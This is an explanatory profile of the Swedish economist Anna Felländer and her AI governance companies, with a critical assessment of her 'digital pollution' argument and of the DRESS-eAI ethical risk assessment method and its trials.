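# Anna Felländer on AI ethics risk assessment and sustainable AI governance

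## Felländer's career and the organisations she founded

Anna Felländer is a Swedish economist who works on the ethical risks of artificial intelligence, meaning the chance that an AI system unintentionally harms people's rights or interests. She spent almost nine years in the Swedish government and six at a large bank before she co-founded the AI Sustainability Center in Stockholm in 2018. The Center became a software company, anch.AI, which later merged into the Canadian-Swedish firm Asenion. All three have worked on AI governance, the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation controls how it builds and uses AI.

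Felländer's approach to AI ethics comes from economics. She calls discrimination and privacy intrusions by AI systems "digital pollution" and treats them as negative externalities, which are harms that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it. A factory creates one when its smoke dirties the neighbours' air without the owner paying for it.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act matters more to her business than any other law. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Most other uses carry light duties or none.

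### Government, Swedbank and advisory posts

Felländer studied economics at the Stockholm School of Economics and worked as an economics reporter at the daily *Dagens Nyheter*. According to her 2020 *Curriculum Vitae*, she was a government economist from January 2002 to November 2010, working as a macroeconomic analyst at the Ministry of Finance and as chief macroeconomic and financial market analyst in the crisis management secretariat of the Prime Minister's Office. The latter post covered the 2008 financial crisis. *Anna Felländer*, a company biography on The Org, an online staff directory, gives her title in that post as Head of Financial Analysis. It traces her interest in multidisciplinary work to the crisis, when she found that conventional statistics missed patterns that other disciplines could detect.

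She moved to Swedbank, one of Sweden's largest retail banks, in November 2010 and stayed until September 2016. Her CV lists four titles for those years without separate dates: group chief economist, "digital and futuring economist", head of macro research, and client executive for bank relations. According to two government reports, she was still chief economist in June 2015, and by the end of 2016 her author's note described her as the bank's economist for digitalisation and the future. Women in Tech's *Anna Felländer*, a speaker biography for a Swedish technology conference, describes her as chief economist until she began her AI research, which omits the job in which she moved from interest rates and growth forecasts to technology.

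After Swedbank, she held several overlapping posts. She was a senior adviser at Boston Consulting Group from October 2016 to January 2019. She became an adviser on digitalisation to the Swedish government in March 2017 and joined the affiliated faculty of the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm in July 2017, and she held both posts until July 2019. During the last of those years she was also a government expert in the Delegation for Circular Economy. The Swedish House of Finance's *Anna Felländer new Visiting Fellow* (2017) reports that she was also a fellow at that research centre from May 2017, with the task of linking its researchers to people in the industry.

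Accounts of her career disagree about when the KTH research began. Women in Tech gives 2016, while her own CV gives 2017. The difference matters because her companies count the age of their method from 2016. Felländer's slides *Innovation humans can trust* (2024) date the start of the research behind anch.AI to that year, as does the announcement of the Asenion merger. Yet the first project with a public record, a small state grant, dates from April 2018. She probably took up the question in 2016 and began work on a method later.

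### Writing on digitalisation before AI

Felländer's early publications are mostly about the benefits of digital technology and how official statistics fail to register them. In March 2015 the Swedish government appointed her as an expert to its Digitalisation Commission, which it had set up in 2012 to advance its IT policy. She wrote a chapter for the commission's anthology, *Om Sverige i framtiden* (2015), published in SOU, the state's series of inquiry reports. The chapter covered hidden productivity gains, downward pressure on prices and deep changes in the labour market. Its themes for policymakers included better measurement of productivity and flexible rules to protect consumers and workers.

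That same year, Felländer co-wrote *Sharing economy: Embracing change with caution* (Ingram Bogusz, Teigland and Felländer, 2015), a report on how people rent out or exchange spare rooms, cars or labour through digital platforms. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' summary, *The Sharing Economy is focus in new report by SSE researchers*, these services aim to put idle goods and skills to use by matching supply with demand at low cost. Felländer and her co-authors saw large potential for work and production in Sweden and thought the country could do more to support the sector. She also served as an expert on a government inquiry into the taxi trade.

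Her fullest statement of the period was a chapter in Digitaliseringskommissionen's *Digitaliseringens effekter på individ och samhälle* (2016), written with the economist Stefan Fölster and Claire Ingram (the Ingram Bogusz of the sharing-economy report). The commission left responsibility for the content with the writers. The chapter is about consumer surplus, the value people get from something above the price they pay, which gross domestic product (GDP) has never included. It argues that digitalisation has widened the gap between GDP and the value people get, because many digital services are free, services improve without costing more, and people save time that statistics don't record.

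One example is a smartphone that cost SEK 3,000 in 2016. In 2000 a buyer would have paid about SEK 6,900 for the separate devices it replaces, including a satellite navigator, a simple computer and a video camera. Few people would have bought them all, so Felländer and her co-writers assume a gain of about SEK 5,000 per consumer over fifteen years. That equals extra growth in disposable income of 0.2 per cent a year, which GDP does not include.

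A second example is a thought experiment in which half of all production and consumption moves, over 32 years, into virtual worlds that statisticians cannot observe, while the true total grows by 2 per cent a year. The economy reaches nearly 1.9 times its original size, but the visible half is only about 0.94 times that original size, so measured growth over the whole period is roughly zero.

They therefore proposed that Statistics Sweden experiment with supplementary accounts for the digital economy and put a price on saved time. They also proposed that the central bank be free to raise interest rates in good years even when inflation is low, since digital competition holds prices down anyway and cheap credit may inflate asset bubbles.

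The writers admit that their calculations are rough. They also report recent studies in which other economists found that mismeasurement explains little of the slowdown in productivity growth. They reply that the gains they have in mind lie outside what GDP is designed to measure, which is fair. Their answer to another objection, that unmeasured gains existed before digitalisation too, is less convincing. They grant the point and say only that a better picture of growth is needed today. But their case depends on the unmeasured gains having grown, and two worked examples cannot establish that.

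This chapter already discusses externalities, but as benefits. Each new Facebook user makes the network more useful to the others, and someone who buys a self-driving car may make the road safer for people who haven't bought one. The chapter also briefly mentions that users often give data about themselves in exchange for free services, and that popular platforms lock their users in. In her later work on AI, Felländer uses the same concept to examine harms.

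### The AI Sustainability Center

Between April 2018 and January 2019, Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, gave SEK 480,000 to Felländer's company, Anna Felländer AB, for a survey of research on the ethical and social effects of AI. In its account for Vinnova's *AI Ethics and Sustainability* (2019), the project team reported a literature review, case studies, several seminars and a first framework for organisations. The framework was based on four "pitfalls": misuse of data and AI, the bias of the creator, immature AI, and biased data. These pitfalls later became part of DRESS-eAI, the risk assessment method that Felländer published with four researchers in 2022.

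The project also produced the AI Sustainability Center, which Felländer founded in 2018 with Elaine Weidman Grunewald. Felländer calls herself "co-founder" in her CV, but later company texts tend to leave out Weidman Grunewald. The Org, for example, names only Felländer and says she founded anch.AI in 2018, which conflates the company with the Center.

The Center's aim was what it called Sustainable AI, in which effects on people and society count as much as commercial benefits. Other writers use the phrase for AI's energy use and emissions. The Center wanted to give organisations a tool for governing AI by their own values, to prepare them for regulation, and in the long run to help develop standards and certificates. Swedish competitiveness was an explicit goal from the start.

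KTH's *AI Sustainability Center (AISC)* (2025) lists twelve partners:

- the universities of Linköping, Lund and Umeå, and the medical university Karolinska Institutet
- the municipalities of Stockholm and Malmö
- the telecoms operator Telia, Google Sweden, the law firm Cirio and the venture capital firm Creandum
- two smaller technology companies, Sana Labs and Whispr Group

Felländer had ties to the last two. Her CV shows her as expert adviser to Sana Labs and a board member of Whispr Group.

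Vinnova's second grant, SEK 10 million from May 2019 to May 2021, was about twenty times the first and this time went to the Center's own company. During this period the Center tested its framework with partners and collected the results in a database. It also published *Hållbar AI*, a 2019 survey of what researchers knew about the ethical, social and legal problems of AI. In the final account for Vinnova's *Framework for Sustainable AI*, the team reported that it had tried the framework on about 70 per cent of partners, who had "thus avoided pitfalls". If the partners were the twelve on KTH's list, that is eight or nine organisations. The team also stated that parts of the framework had served as input to the EU's high-level expert group on trustworthy AI, but did not specify which parts. These are the grant holder's own claims, and the account contains no comparison with organisations that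 did not use the framework.

### From anch.AI to Asenion

The Center then became a business, anch.AI. It raised USD 2.1 million to launch and develop a subscription software platform for companies, according to CDO Magazine's *Former AI Sustainability Center anch.AI Secures US$2.1 Million in Seed Funding* (2023). Benhamou Global Ventures, a venture capital firm, led the round, joined by Terrain Invest and three private investors, Magnus Rausing, Kent Janér and Fredrik Andersson. The Center's researchers moved to a new, independent Research Institute for Sustainable AI under Ricardo Vinuesa of KTH, which separated research on the method from its sale.

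The platform opened on 22 March 2022. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anch.AI launches free Ethical Governance Platform* (2022), it offered screening, assessment, auditing, mitigation and reporting, and any organisation could use it for free at that stage. The company wanted lawyers, engineers and business managers to look at AI projects together, because it believed most problems came from teams developing AI in isolation.

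Risk assessment and auditing are different jobs, and anch.AI sold tools for both. In a risk assessment, an organisation works out what harm a system might do, how likely and how serious that harm is, and what could prevent it. In an audit, the auditor gathers evidence and reports whether the system, or the organisation behind it, meets a fixed standard. A company can usefully assess its own risks, but an audit is worth much less if the auditor has a stake in the result. A company that runs audit software on its own systems has therefore not had an independent audit.

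At launch, anch.AI had 20 clients, including several Swedish government agencies. Göran Sundin, an AI strategist at the Swedish Tax Agency, said the firm had been a partner for three years, so the relationship dates from the time of the Center. The size of the wider market is less clear. Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that most organisations were still struggling to get any AI into production and that many were ignoring its ethical and regulatory risks. He thought such platforms could help organisations that decided to prioritise ethics.

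Regulation was the firm's main selling point. When it raised its seed money, the AI Act was still a proposal, with fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 30 million euros. By the time of the merger, the Act was law and the top rate had risen to 7 per cent, a figure that appears in the first lines of the merger announcement.

In that deal, Fairly AI, a Canadian firm that tests AI models for fairness, privacy and security, acquired anch.AI. The combined company was named Asenion, after Isaac Asimov and his three laws of robotics. The announcement, which the investor Benhamou Global Ventures reposted as *Fairly AI acquires Anch.AI to launch Asenion*, is undated, but it credits anch.AI with nine years of work on a method that began in 2016, so the deal most likely took place in 2025. David Van Bruwaene of Fairly AI became chief executive, and Felländer became a co-founder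 and head of the European arm.

Asenion's founders said the two firms had together assessed more than 300 enterprise AI models, but gave no breakdown. They also promised customers up to 45 per cent more AI models in production. They cited a study of generative AI governance by the research firm Gartner for that figure, so it does not appear to come from Asenion's own customers. The announcement includes an endorsement from Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at Linköping University, who said he had been part of the anch.AI research "from the start".

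Felländer remains President of Asenion's Europe office, according to Hyperight's *Leading the Human-Centric Shift*, an interview in which she also argues for small, open European models. In May 2026 she also became head of the European branch of the Ethical AI Governance Group (EAIGG), an association of investors, executives and start-up founders. EAIGG (2026) announced that the branch would offer practical frameworks and executive courses on AI leadership. The group's founder, Anik Bose, is a general partner at Benhamou Global Ventures, the firm that led anch.AI's seed round.

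## Her argument that ethical risk is business risk

Felländer argues that badly governed AI first harms people outside the organisation responsible for it, and later harms the organisation itself through fines and lost trust. Preventing that harm is therefore in the organisation's business interest as well as ethical.

She starts from the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, ends up in almost every activity. In a 2022 article for the Swedish legal site nj.se, she warned that unintended ethical and legal failures can grow exponentially if nobody controls AI. "Exponentially" is loose, but her point about scale is sound. A biased lending model affects every applicant the bank has, not just those who would have met with one prejudiced loan officer.

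Felländer extends the argument with an analogy to pollution. She told nj.se in a later interview that digital pollution arises as AI becomes part of daily life. The organisation gains efficiency, while a job applicant whom a biased model rejects suffers the harm.

She sees little outside pressure to stop this. The rules lag behind the technology, and authorities find it hard to apply them to AI. Consumers know too little about how companies use their data, and they cannot easily opt out of the dominant platforms' use of it. She gives the example of Facebook, whose users have no alternative when it makes a mistake. She concludes that organisations must take responsibility themselves.

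Felländer's final step is to argue that acting responsibly is good for business. In her 2024 slides, she gives each part of a company its own reason to buy governance software. The chief executive gains customer trust and protects the company's reputation, the engineers avoid late redesigns, and the compliance team avoids fines under the EU AI Act. *Achieving a Data-driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI* (Felländer, Rebane and colleagues, 2021), the paper on her risk assessment method, adds that organisations have had to shut down several high-profile AI systems after unforeseen harm.

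### The technical silo

Companies have a financial reason to prevent these harms, and Felländer attributes their failure to do so to how they are organised. She writes in the nj.se article that engineers develop AI in a silo, with no requirement to follow the law or their employer's ethical values. Lawyers are not trained to read code, and sometimes only the business team knows where people will use a system or how they might misuse it.

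Her example is the word "fairness", which means different things to engineers and lawyers. Engineers usually measure it with a number, so they might call a hiring model fair if it selects the same share of men and women, or if it makes mistakes equally often for both. A lawyer asks whether the employer treated a particular applicant worse because of her sex. A model that selects equal shares overall can still fail the lawyer's test if it rejects a woman it would have accepted if she were a man.

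Felländer says the engineers' version of fairness has no basis in regulation or the organisation's values and ignores the context of use. That is too sweeping, since at least one common measure, the "four-fifths" comparison of selection rates, comes from US hiring guidelines. But engineers who choose a measure on their own can easily choose the wrong one.

Felländer's evidence that teams work in silos is mostly expert opinion. She and her colleagues report that a lack of cross-functional teams came up repeatedly in panel discussions with companies, public bodies and human rights groups. The participants came from organisations with links to Vinnova or to her Center, so they were probably more inclined than most to agree with her.

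Some of the decisions she has in mind have no purely technical answer. TBTech's *Creating sustainable, trustworthy AI*, a report on a talk she gave in 2021, lists three trade-offs:

- **Explainability against accuracy.** A complex model may predict loan defaults better than a simple one but give a rejected applicant no reason she can understand.
- **Fairness against precision.** Adjusting a model so that it treats groups alike can make its predictions less exact. For a device that measures heart rate, Felländer would put precision first.
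- **Profits against values.** A recommendation engine may sell more by steering people's choices, at the expense of their right to decide for themselves.

She wants organisations to make these choices openly, with lawyers and managers involved. Otherwise, an algorithm built to meet a sales target makes them in ways its coders never see.

The trade-offs are not always real, though. In the same talk, Felländer mentioned facial recognition software that failed to recognise black people. More representative training data would make such software both fairer and more accurate. She also described a lending system that approves a man and rejects a woman with the same credit score. Treating them equally should reduce the system's precision only slightly, if at all.

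The trade-off between profits and values complicates Felländer's wider argument that ethical risk is business risk. If unethical AI always lost money in the end, an organisation would never have to choose between the two. By including this trade-off, she concedes that acting on one's values sometimes costs money and brings no return.

### The 2019 inventory

Much of the research behind her account of the harms is in *Sustainable AI* (Larsson, Anneroth and colleagues, 2019), the English version of the Center's *Hållbar AI*. Felländer led the project and was one of the six authors. They concluded that researchers and developers had not done enough to build ethical, social and legal questions into AI studies and systems.

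The literature review covers problems of bias, accountability, malicious use, and transparency. On bias, it describes a test in which three commercial systems that infer gender from photographs made most of their errors on women with darker skin. It also describes an Amazon recruitment tool that had learned to rank men above women.

Its discussion of accountability includes the case of a woman killed by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. The authors expect such accidents to damage public trust even if self-driving cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers. That supports Felländer's view that lost trust is a real cost. It also suggests that the cost depends on how visible the harm is, so companies may lose little trust over discrimination that the public doesn't notice.

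Outsiders may find it hard to detect that sort of harm. Testing a platform for bias often requires fake user profiles or large numbers of repeated queries, and the review notes that a US computer fraud law let companies block both. It also lists seven obstacles to transparency, including trade secrets and the risk that people will game a system once they understand it.

For the bibliometric part, the team searched the Web of Science database in November 2018 for publications that combined AI terms with terms such as "ethic", "legal" and "accountability". They found 2,706, three-quarters of them published after 2011. From the 141,083 references in these publications, they mapped the 731 journals with at least ten citations. The journals formed five clusters: law, psychology, computer science, medicine and social science. The team also mapped 306 terms that appeared at least 20 times. "Ethics"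 was among the most common, while "accountability" and "social bias" were rarer. The very broad search counted "big data" and "robotics" as AI terms, so the total probably includes many publications with little relevance to ethical risk. A narrower search produced a sample of only 46 articles.

Three sector studies follow. The one on medicine has the most telling case, a contraceptive app that estimates fertile days from body temperature. After hundreds of complaints about unwanted pregnancies, the Swedish Medical Products Agency reviewed the app and approved it once the company had made the risk clearer in the instructions. The regulator did act, but much of the responsibility ended up with the customer, and the authors point out that this leaves a problem for users who cannot understand the instructions.

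Telecom operators use AI to predict traffic and repair faults in networks with 5.7 billion mobile subscribers. Hospitals and transport systems run their own AI tools over the same networks, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for a failure. The study of digital platforms covers whether an automated system should reproduce its users' biases or counteract them, and whose norms should apply when a platform operates in many countries.

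Larsson and colleagues recommend more focused work on regulation, including how existing law applies to AI and how authorities can keep up. They also call for research across disciplines that involves business and the public sector, and for more knowledge about trust, especially about social bias and the link between transparency and accountability.

The inventory is good evidence that AI harms people in ways its makers did not intend. It contains no estimate of what those harms cost the companies responsible, and its first recommendation is about regulation, not voluntary action by business.

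### Rival meanings of "sustainable AI"

The Center's social meaning of "sustainable AI" competes with an environmental one that many researchers now use.

The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe distinguishes AI for sustainability, such as a model that tracks deforestation, from the sustainability of AI itself, meaning the energy and materials it consumes. *Beware of sustainable AI! Uses and abuses of a worthy goal* (Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel, 2023) quotes her definition of sustainable AI as a movement to change the whole life cycle of AI products "towards greater ecological integrity and social justice". This definition can include Felländer's concerns, but it also explicitly includes ecology.

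The literature on AI's environmental harm is growing fast. *The ethics in sustainable AI* (2026) reviewed 92 papers on the subject. Its search query returned 761 documents in March 2024 and 2,144 in September 2025, although the reviewers expect most of the newer ones to be irrelevant to their question. Lucivero, in *AI and environmental sustainability*, uses "digital pollution" in a second sense, for the physical and ecological effects of AI infrastructure, including toxic emissions.

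Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel worry about misuse of the word "sustainable". The label makes a technology more acceptable to the public and to politicians, so companies have an interest in claiming it on weak grounds, a practice known as ethics-washing. The three propose assessing the social and environmental effects of both the purposes an AI system serves and the way people make and run it. A system that does well on only some of these counts has "thin" sustainability. A system that does well on all that apply has "thick" sustainability, the only kind they think justifies the label.

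By that standard, Felländer's usage is narrow. It centres on the social effects of AI, so an organisation could meet her definition with a fair model that runs on coal power. The search terms in the 2019 inventory included none for energy, water or emissions.

Her use of "sustainable" has a practical advantage. Large companies already have sustainability staff and report on sustainability to their boards, so the word gives AI ethics a place in an existing routine. It also fits her pollution analogy. But it causes confusion, especially now that data centres' use of power and water is a public issue. A reader who sees "AI pollution" today may well think of power stations. In her 2024 slides, Felländer uses "trustworthy" AI instead, which avoids the problem.

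### Who pays for the harm?

To call a negative externality a business risk, Felländer needs something that sends the cost back to the organisation.

Suppose that prevention costs an organisation *c*. If it does nothing, the harm comes to light with probability *p* and costs the organisation *L* in fines and lost customers. Self-interest favours prevention only if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. For society, prevention is worthwhile whenever the harm to outsiders, *H*, is greater than *c*. As an invented example, suppose the harm is SEK 10 million, prevention costs SEK 2 million, the loss on exposure is SEK 20 million and the probability of exposure is 5 per cent. Society would gain SEK 8 million from prevention, but the organisation's expected loss is only SEK 1 million, so it saves money by letting the harm happen.

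Felländer's premises make *p* × *L* small. Fines are unlikely if regulators lag behind, and few users will leave if they cannot see the harm and have nowhere else to go. The same premises lead her to say organisations must take responsibility, but they also weaken the financial reason for doing so. In her Hyperight interview, she says the large technology companies did not answer for their AI pollution when she began and still do not. If ungoverned AI were reliably bad for business, those companies would probably have noticed in the decade or so since.

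The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar used much the same analogy to reach a different conclusion. In *Data Pollution* (2018), he argues that the information people give to companies can harm others and degrade public goods, and that private lawsuits, contracts and disclosure rules fail to control this harm, as they failed with industrial pollution. He therefore looks to the tools of environmental law, such as limits on production, a counterpart to the carbon tax, and liability for emissions. Although he is concerned with data and Felländer with the behaviour of AI systems, the same economic reasoning applies. When a cost falls on outsiders, the usual remedy is a law that makes the polluter pay.

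Felländer's reply is that regulation and trust are now turning the harm into a cost. The AI Act raises both the chance of a penalty and its size. In the 2022 nj.se article, she told companies they could treat the Act as an administrative wet blanket or as an opportunity to build trustworthy business models. According to TBTech, she also expects European rules to give companies there a competitive edge.

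This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. Ethical risk becomes business risk because lawmakers have made it so, and only as far as authorities enforce the law. The argument from trust is strongest where customers can discover a harm and leave, as they often can with a bank or a retailer. It is much weaker for a dominant platform. It is also weak for a public agency such as a tax authority, because people cannot switch to another one. Several of anch.AI's early clients were public agencies.

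### Does responsible AI pay?

Recent survey evidence gives Felländer's argument some support but does not settle it. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 respondents from organisations with at least 250 employees. Respondents whose organisations regularly audited and assessed their AI systems were over three times as likely to report high value from generative AI. Those whose organisations invested in governance products from outside suppliers were 1.9 times as likely to do so, and those whose organisations provided ethics training were 1.7 times as likely.

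These are correlations between answers to a questionnaire. Well-run companies may be better at both governance and AI, and those that already profit from AI have more money to spend on assessing it. The largest published multiple, 3.3, was for organisations that had extended generative AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users. Cause and effect could easily be reversed here, since companies tend to expand what already works. Kjell Carlsson, a Gartner analyst, also said that some governance practices only reduce risk and help with legal compliance. The assessments covered performance as well as compliance, so they were not necessarily ethical reviews.

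Asenion's promise of "up to 45%" more AI models in production has a narrower basis. The launch text that Benhamou Global Ventures reposted cites a Gartner study without giving its title. The source is probably *AI Maturity Matters* (Litan, 2025), a Gartner report used in marketing by Monitaur, which also sells governance software. According to Monitaur's summary, organisations with mature AI governance get 45 per cent of their prototypes into production, compared with 31 per cent for those with low maturity.

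The difference is 14 percentage points, but 45 is also about 45 per cent more than 31, so Asenion's wording is defensible as a ratio, whether or not the company worked it out that way. The figures compare different organisations, so they don't show that buying a governance platform moves a company from 31 to 45. Only 14 per cent of the organisations using AI had reached high maturity.

A second Gartner figure of 45 per cent instead concerns how long AI projects last. In a survey of 432 respondents, Gartner (2025) found that 45 per cent of leaders in organisations with high AI maturity said their projects stayed in production for at least three years, against 20 per cent where maturity was low. Maturity here refers to skill with AI in general, of which governance is one part.

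The baseline is uncertain too. A year earlier, Gartner (2024) found that 48 per cent of AI projects reached production on average. That is higher than Litan's figure for the best-governed organisations, but the two studies probably counted different things.

The production rate is an odd measure of responsible AI, because it falls when a governance team does its job and stops a discriminatory hiring model before launch.

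## How the DRESS-eAI risk assessment works and how well it has been tested

DRESS-eAI is Felländer's attempt to put her argument into practice. Staff answer a long questionnaire about one AI system, then meet to work out whom it might harm and who should prevent that. She developed the method with the researchers Jonathan Rebane, Stefan Larsson, Mattias Wiggberg and Fredrik Heintz. They posted a first account in 2021 and published the full one in the journal *Digital Society* in August 2022.

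DRESS-eAI stands for Data-driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI. "Data-driven" refers to a database of answers from past assessments, which the team uses to improve the questions and compare organisations. The method does not analyse the AI system's own data or model.

### Risks, pitfalls and fundamentals

The work began with the 2019 inventory. Felländer and colleagues concluded from it that the field had concentrated on technical risks and neglected organisational ones. They then listed eight risks, each tied to a right such as privacy or fair treatment:

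- privacy intrusion
- amplified discrimination
- violation of autonomy, for example by manipulating people's decisions
- social exclusion and segregation
- harm to physical safety
- harm to the security of information
- misinformation and disinformation
- loss of access to public services

To find the causes of these risks, the team held round tables, panel discussions and seminars in Stockholm over several years from 2018. Eighteen organisations took part, including Ericsson, Microsoft Sweden, the Swedish Tax Agency and Human Rights Watch. The published list of roles adds up to 103 experts. Board representatives from multinational business were the largest group, at 11, followed by legal practitioners and machine learning researchers, with ten each. Advocates for human rights and children's rights also took part, but the list has no category for people who had been subject to an AI decision.

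The experts agreed on four root causes, the pitfalls that also formed the basis of the Center's first framework:

- Misuse or overuse of data: the system intrudes too far into private data, or people use it for something it was not meant for.
- Bias of the creator: developers build in their own values, knowingly or not, or don't understand what will happen when the system spreads.
- Immature data and AI: the developers have not trained the model enough, or lack representative data.
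- Data bias: the data do not reflect reality, or do not reflect the reality the organisation would prefer.

They also agreed on four "fundamentals" that an organisation needs to avoid the pitfalls. Accountability means that the organisation can justify its decisions to the people they affect. Governance means that it sets policies and checks whether people follow them. Explainability means that it can give users a reason they can understand, while transparency means that it can trace how the system reached a result and find the cause of any harm.

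The researchers analysed their notes from the exercises and sent the results to 20 "independent" expert groups for comment, although they drew these groups from the organisations that had taken part. This is a sensible way to draft categories but weak evidence that the list is complete.

The categories also overlap. Felländer and colleagues cite the same two studies as examples of both immature data and data bias. One is the gender-recognition test from the 2019 inventory. A training set with too few darker-skinned women fits either category.

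### The six phases

The team modelled the process on ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk of any kind, because many organisations already work that way.

- Phase A, scoping: the team describes the system, its purpose and the people it affects. It also fills in three surveys, on the organisation, its readiness for ethically risky AI, and the system itself.
- Phase B, risk scan: staff in different roles answer more than 150 questions.
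- Phase C, risk assessment: a mixed group turns the weak spots into concrete scenarios and ranks them.
- Phase D, mitigation: the group chooses countermeasures and names a "risk owner" for each prioritised scenario.
- Phase E, stakeholder engagement: the organisation asks affected people what they think of the plan and may change it.
- Phase F, review: the team repeats the scan to see what has improved.

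The risk scan is the most distinctive part. Each question is tagged with a fundamental, a pitfall and the role that should answer it, such as legal, technical or human resources. The possible answers are "yes", "in progress", "not sure" and "no". Each question can have only one pitfall, so the team chose the one that best matched the question's stage in the AI life cycle.

One published question is whether the team has tested the model's results for fairness to different groups, for instance by comparing error rates. Felländer and colleagues tag it as governance, data bias and technical. Suppose a bank is developing a loan model and its lead developer answers "no". In the phase C workshop, a lawyer and a branch manager help write a scenario in which the model turns down creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. The group labels it amplified discrimination, judges it fairly likely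 and very serious, and places it on a heat map, a grid of likelihood against severity.

In phase D, the group makes the head of lending the risk owner and decides that the developers must compare error rates before launch and correct any large gap. The developers find that the model wrongly rejects 9 per cent of creditworthy women and 4 per cent of creditworthy men, and they retrain it. In phase F, the answer to the question changes to "yes".

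The bank would also have answered "yes" if it had found the gap and not fixed it, because the question covers only whether a test took place and none of the four answer options records the result. A good workshop would reveal an unfixed gap, but the scan alone cannot.

The assessors also use the scan for a gap analysis, in which they match the organisation's stated AI principles to the relevant questions and compare the principles with the answers. If the bank promises fair lending on its website, the developer's first "no" shows that the promise had not reached the people building the model.

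The 2022 paper contains no scoring formula. Felländer and colleagues rank scenarios by qualitative judgement and don't state how much an "in progress" answer counts, how answers add up to exposure to a pitfall, or what makes a scenario "likely". Without a published rule, an outsider can't recalculate a risk profile from the answers, and two groups may well put the same scenario in different squares. *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (2024) describes how other frameworks also have to combine different kinds of risk into one verdict.

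### The job-seeker and tax fraud cases

Felländer and colleagues report two trials, both in organisations they do not name.

The first concerned a system that estimated how far job seekers were from the labour market. A deep learning model, a neural network with many layers, profiled each person on 64 features, using data such as education and language skills. Fixed rules then sorted people into three categories. A caseworker could change the category, although the 2021 version adds that this depended on the profiling outcome. The main early worry was discrimination against groups such as foreign-born women.

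The assessors found nine scenarios that were both likely and severe, mostly related to data bias and the creator's bias. The organisation redesigned the caseworkers' screen to prevent misuse of the results, wrote statements of the system's purpose and added ways to explain its output. It also set up a permanent group from different departments to support developers on ethics. Felländer and colleagues report that the organisation could then scale up the system.

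These are real changes, but none of the reported actions involved comparing results for foreign-born women with those for other job seekers, so the original worry remains unresolved. According to the assessment, the organisation also still needed an approach to fairness for its future systems.

The second trial took place before the system existed. An organisation planned to use AI to select transactions on online marketplaces for a tax fraud review, and the software would run inside the marketplaces' own systems. The assessment showed that the organisation had no clear strategy for ethical AI, nobody accountable for the risks and no way to monitor AI systems. A year later, it had a policy and a plan to set up a steering committee.

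Both trials led to changes in paperwork, roles and, in the trial involving job seekers, software. Neither measured harm before and after. The trials had no comparison group and didn't test a rival method, and Felländer and colleagues don't report results from any repeated scan. An organisation worried enough to volunteer might have written a policy within a year anyway. The cases do support what Felländer and colleagues mean by "validation", which is that staff could use the method at the development and planning stages.

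The team also improved the questionnaire. After the job-seeker trial, they added a role for the business owner because many risks came from how the business side used the system. They also found from feedback after repeated use that some questions were badly worded. Respondents misread one about whether the organisation had an automated process for validating data. The team meant to detect automation without human oversight, so "yes" was the worrying answer. They reworded the question to ask about an automated process with human oversight.

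The job-seeker system probably belonged to the Swedish Public Employment Service (Arbetsförmedlingen), which announced a three-year partnership with the AI Sustainability Center to apply the Center's framework to its use of AI. If so, later research is less encouraging. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (de Fine Licht and Berman, 2024) found that the agency's neural network for assessing job seekers was opaque, that managers lacked technical understanding of it, and that pressure for efficiency often took priority over ethics and the involvement of those affected. The paper was not designed to evaluate DRESS-eAI, and the agency may have changed the system between the two studies, but explanation was one of the things the trial was supposed to have improved.

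Berman examines the same issue more directly in *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, analysing the wording of the agency's AI-based decisions to see how far job seekers can understand and appeal them. A questionnaire for staff cannot provide that kind of evidence.

### Self-reporting and competing interests

After the 2021 version, Felländer and colleagues added a section in which they acknowledge several weaknesses. They recommend having someone independent review the answers, or having several people answer the same questions, because staff may answer wrongly. The method does not directly test for bias in the training data or the model's performance, and it is not a full check of compliance with the AI Act. It also takes time and expertise that smaller organisations may not have.

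They treat wrong answers mainly as error and bias, but incentives are at least as big a problem. A product owner who wants to launch next month has a reason to answer "yes", and a junior developer may not want to contradict her in a workshop. Murashova, Lindblom and colleagues encountered the issue of power relationships while developing a similar method with Norwegian organisations, but concluded that such assessments are feasible (*Ethical Risk Assessment of AI in Practice Methodology*, 2025).

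Even an honest assessment may change little. The steering committee is a small example, since it was still only a plan after a year. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) makes the general point that identifying risks does not ensure that anyone avoids them, and also calls for independent audits and oversight bodies.

All five authors list anch.AI as an affiliation, and four also list a university, but they declare no competing interests. The company had turned from a think tank into a software developer in 2021, according to AI Magazine's *anch.AI*, and the journal received the manuscript on 2 March 2022, less than three weeks before the platform opened. In the paper, the authors direct organisations with limited resources to the free version on the company's website. They should have declared a competing interest, even though their affiliations are visible on the first page,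 because a company that sells a method stands to gain from a paper that finds it effective.

Outsiders cannot check the findings either, because the data are withheld to protect the participating organisations' right to privacy. That is a fair reason to withhold raw answers, but it doesn't rule out publishing anonymous totals. Almost 200 AI uses have been screened, according to AI4Europe's company profile *anch.AI*. Even a count of how many "no" answers had become "yes" by phase F would be better evidence than two case studies.

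### The pilot in Swedish government agencies

No outside researcher appears to have published an evaluation of DRESS-eAI. The best-documented use beyond the original paper is a pilot by Sweden's Gender Equality Agency and anch.AI, with funding from Vinnova. Because anch.AI took part, the pilot is not independent.

According to the project's report, *AI och jämställdhet i statlig förvaltning*, the partners applied the method at the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency. The Tax Agency used AI to sort free-text comments in tax returns into about 50 subjects and pass them to the right official. The group realised that women and men may write differently, so the system might classify one sex's comments less accurately. The subject categories might also suit one sex better. The Social Insurance Agency had a shared platform for building AI models, and the main concern there was that staff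 would check only what the law required and leave out experts on gender equality.

These are plausible risks that a purely technical team could easily miss, and the agencies reported that mixed teams got better at spotting them. But the report describes all of them as potential and theoretical. Nobody measured whether the tax system misread women's comments more often than men's. The partners also had to write new questions about gender equality because the standard scan didn't cover as much as they wanted.

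### Alternatives to DRESS-eAI

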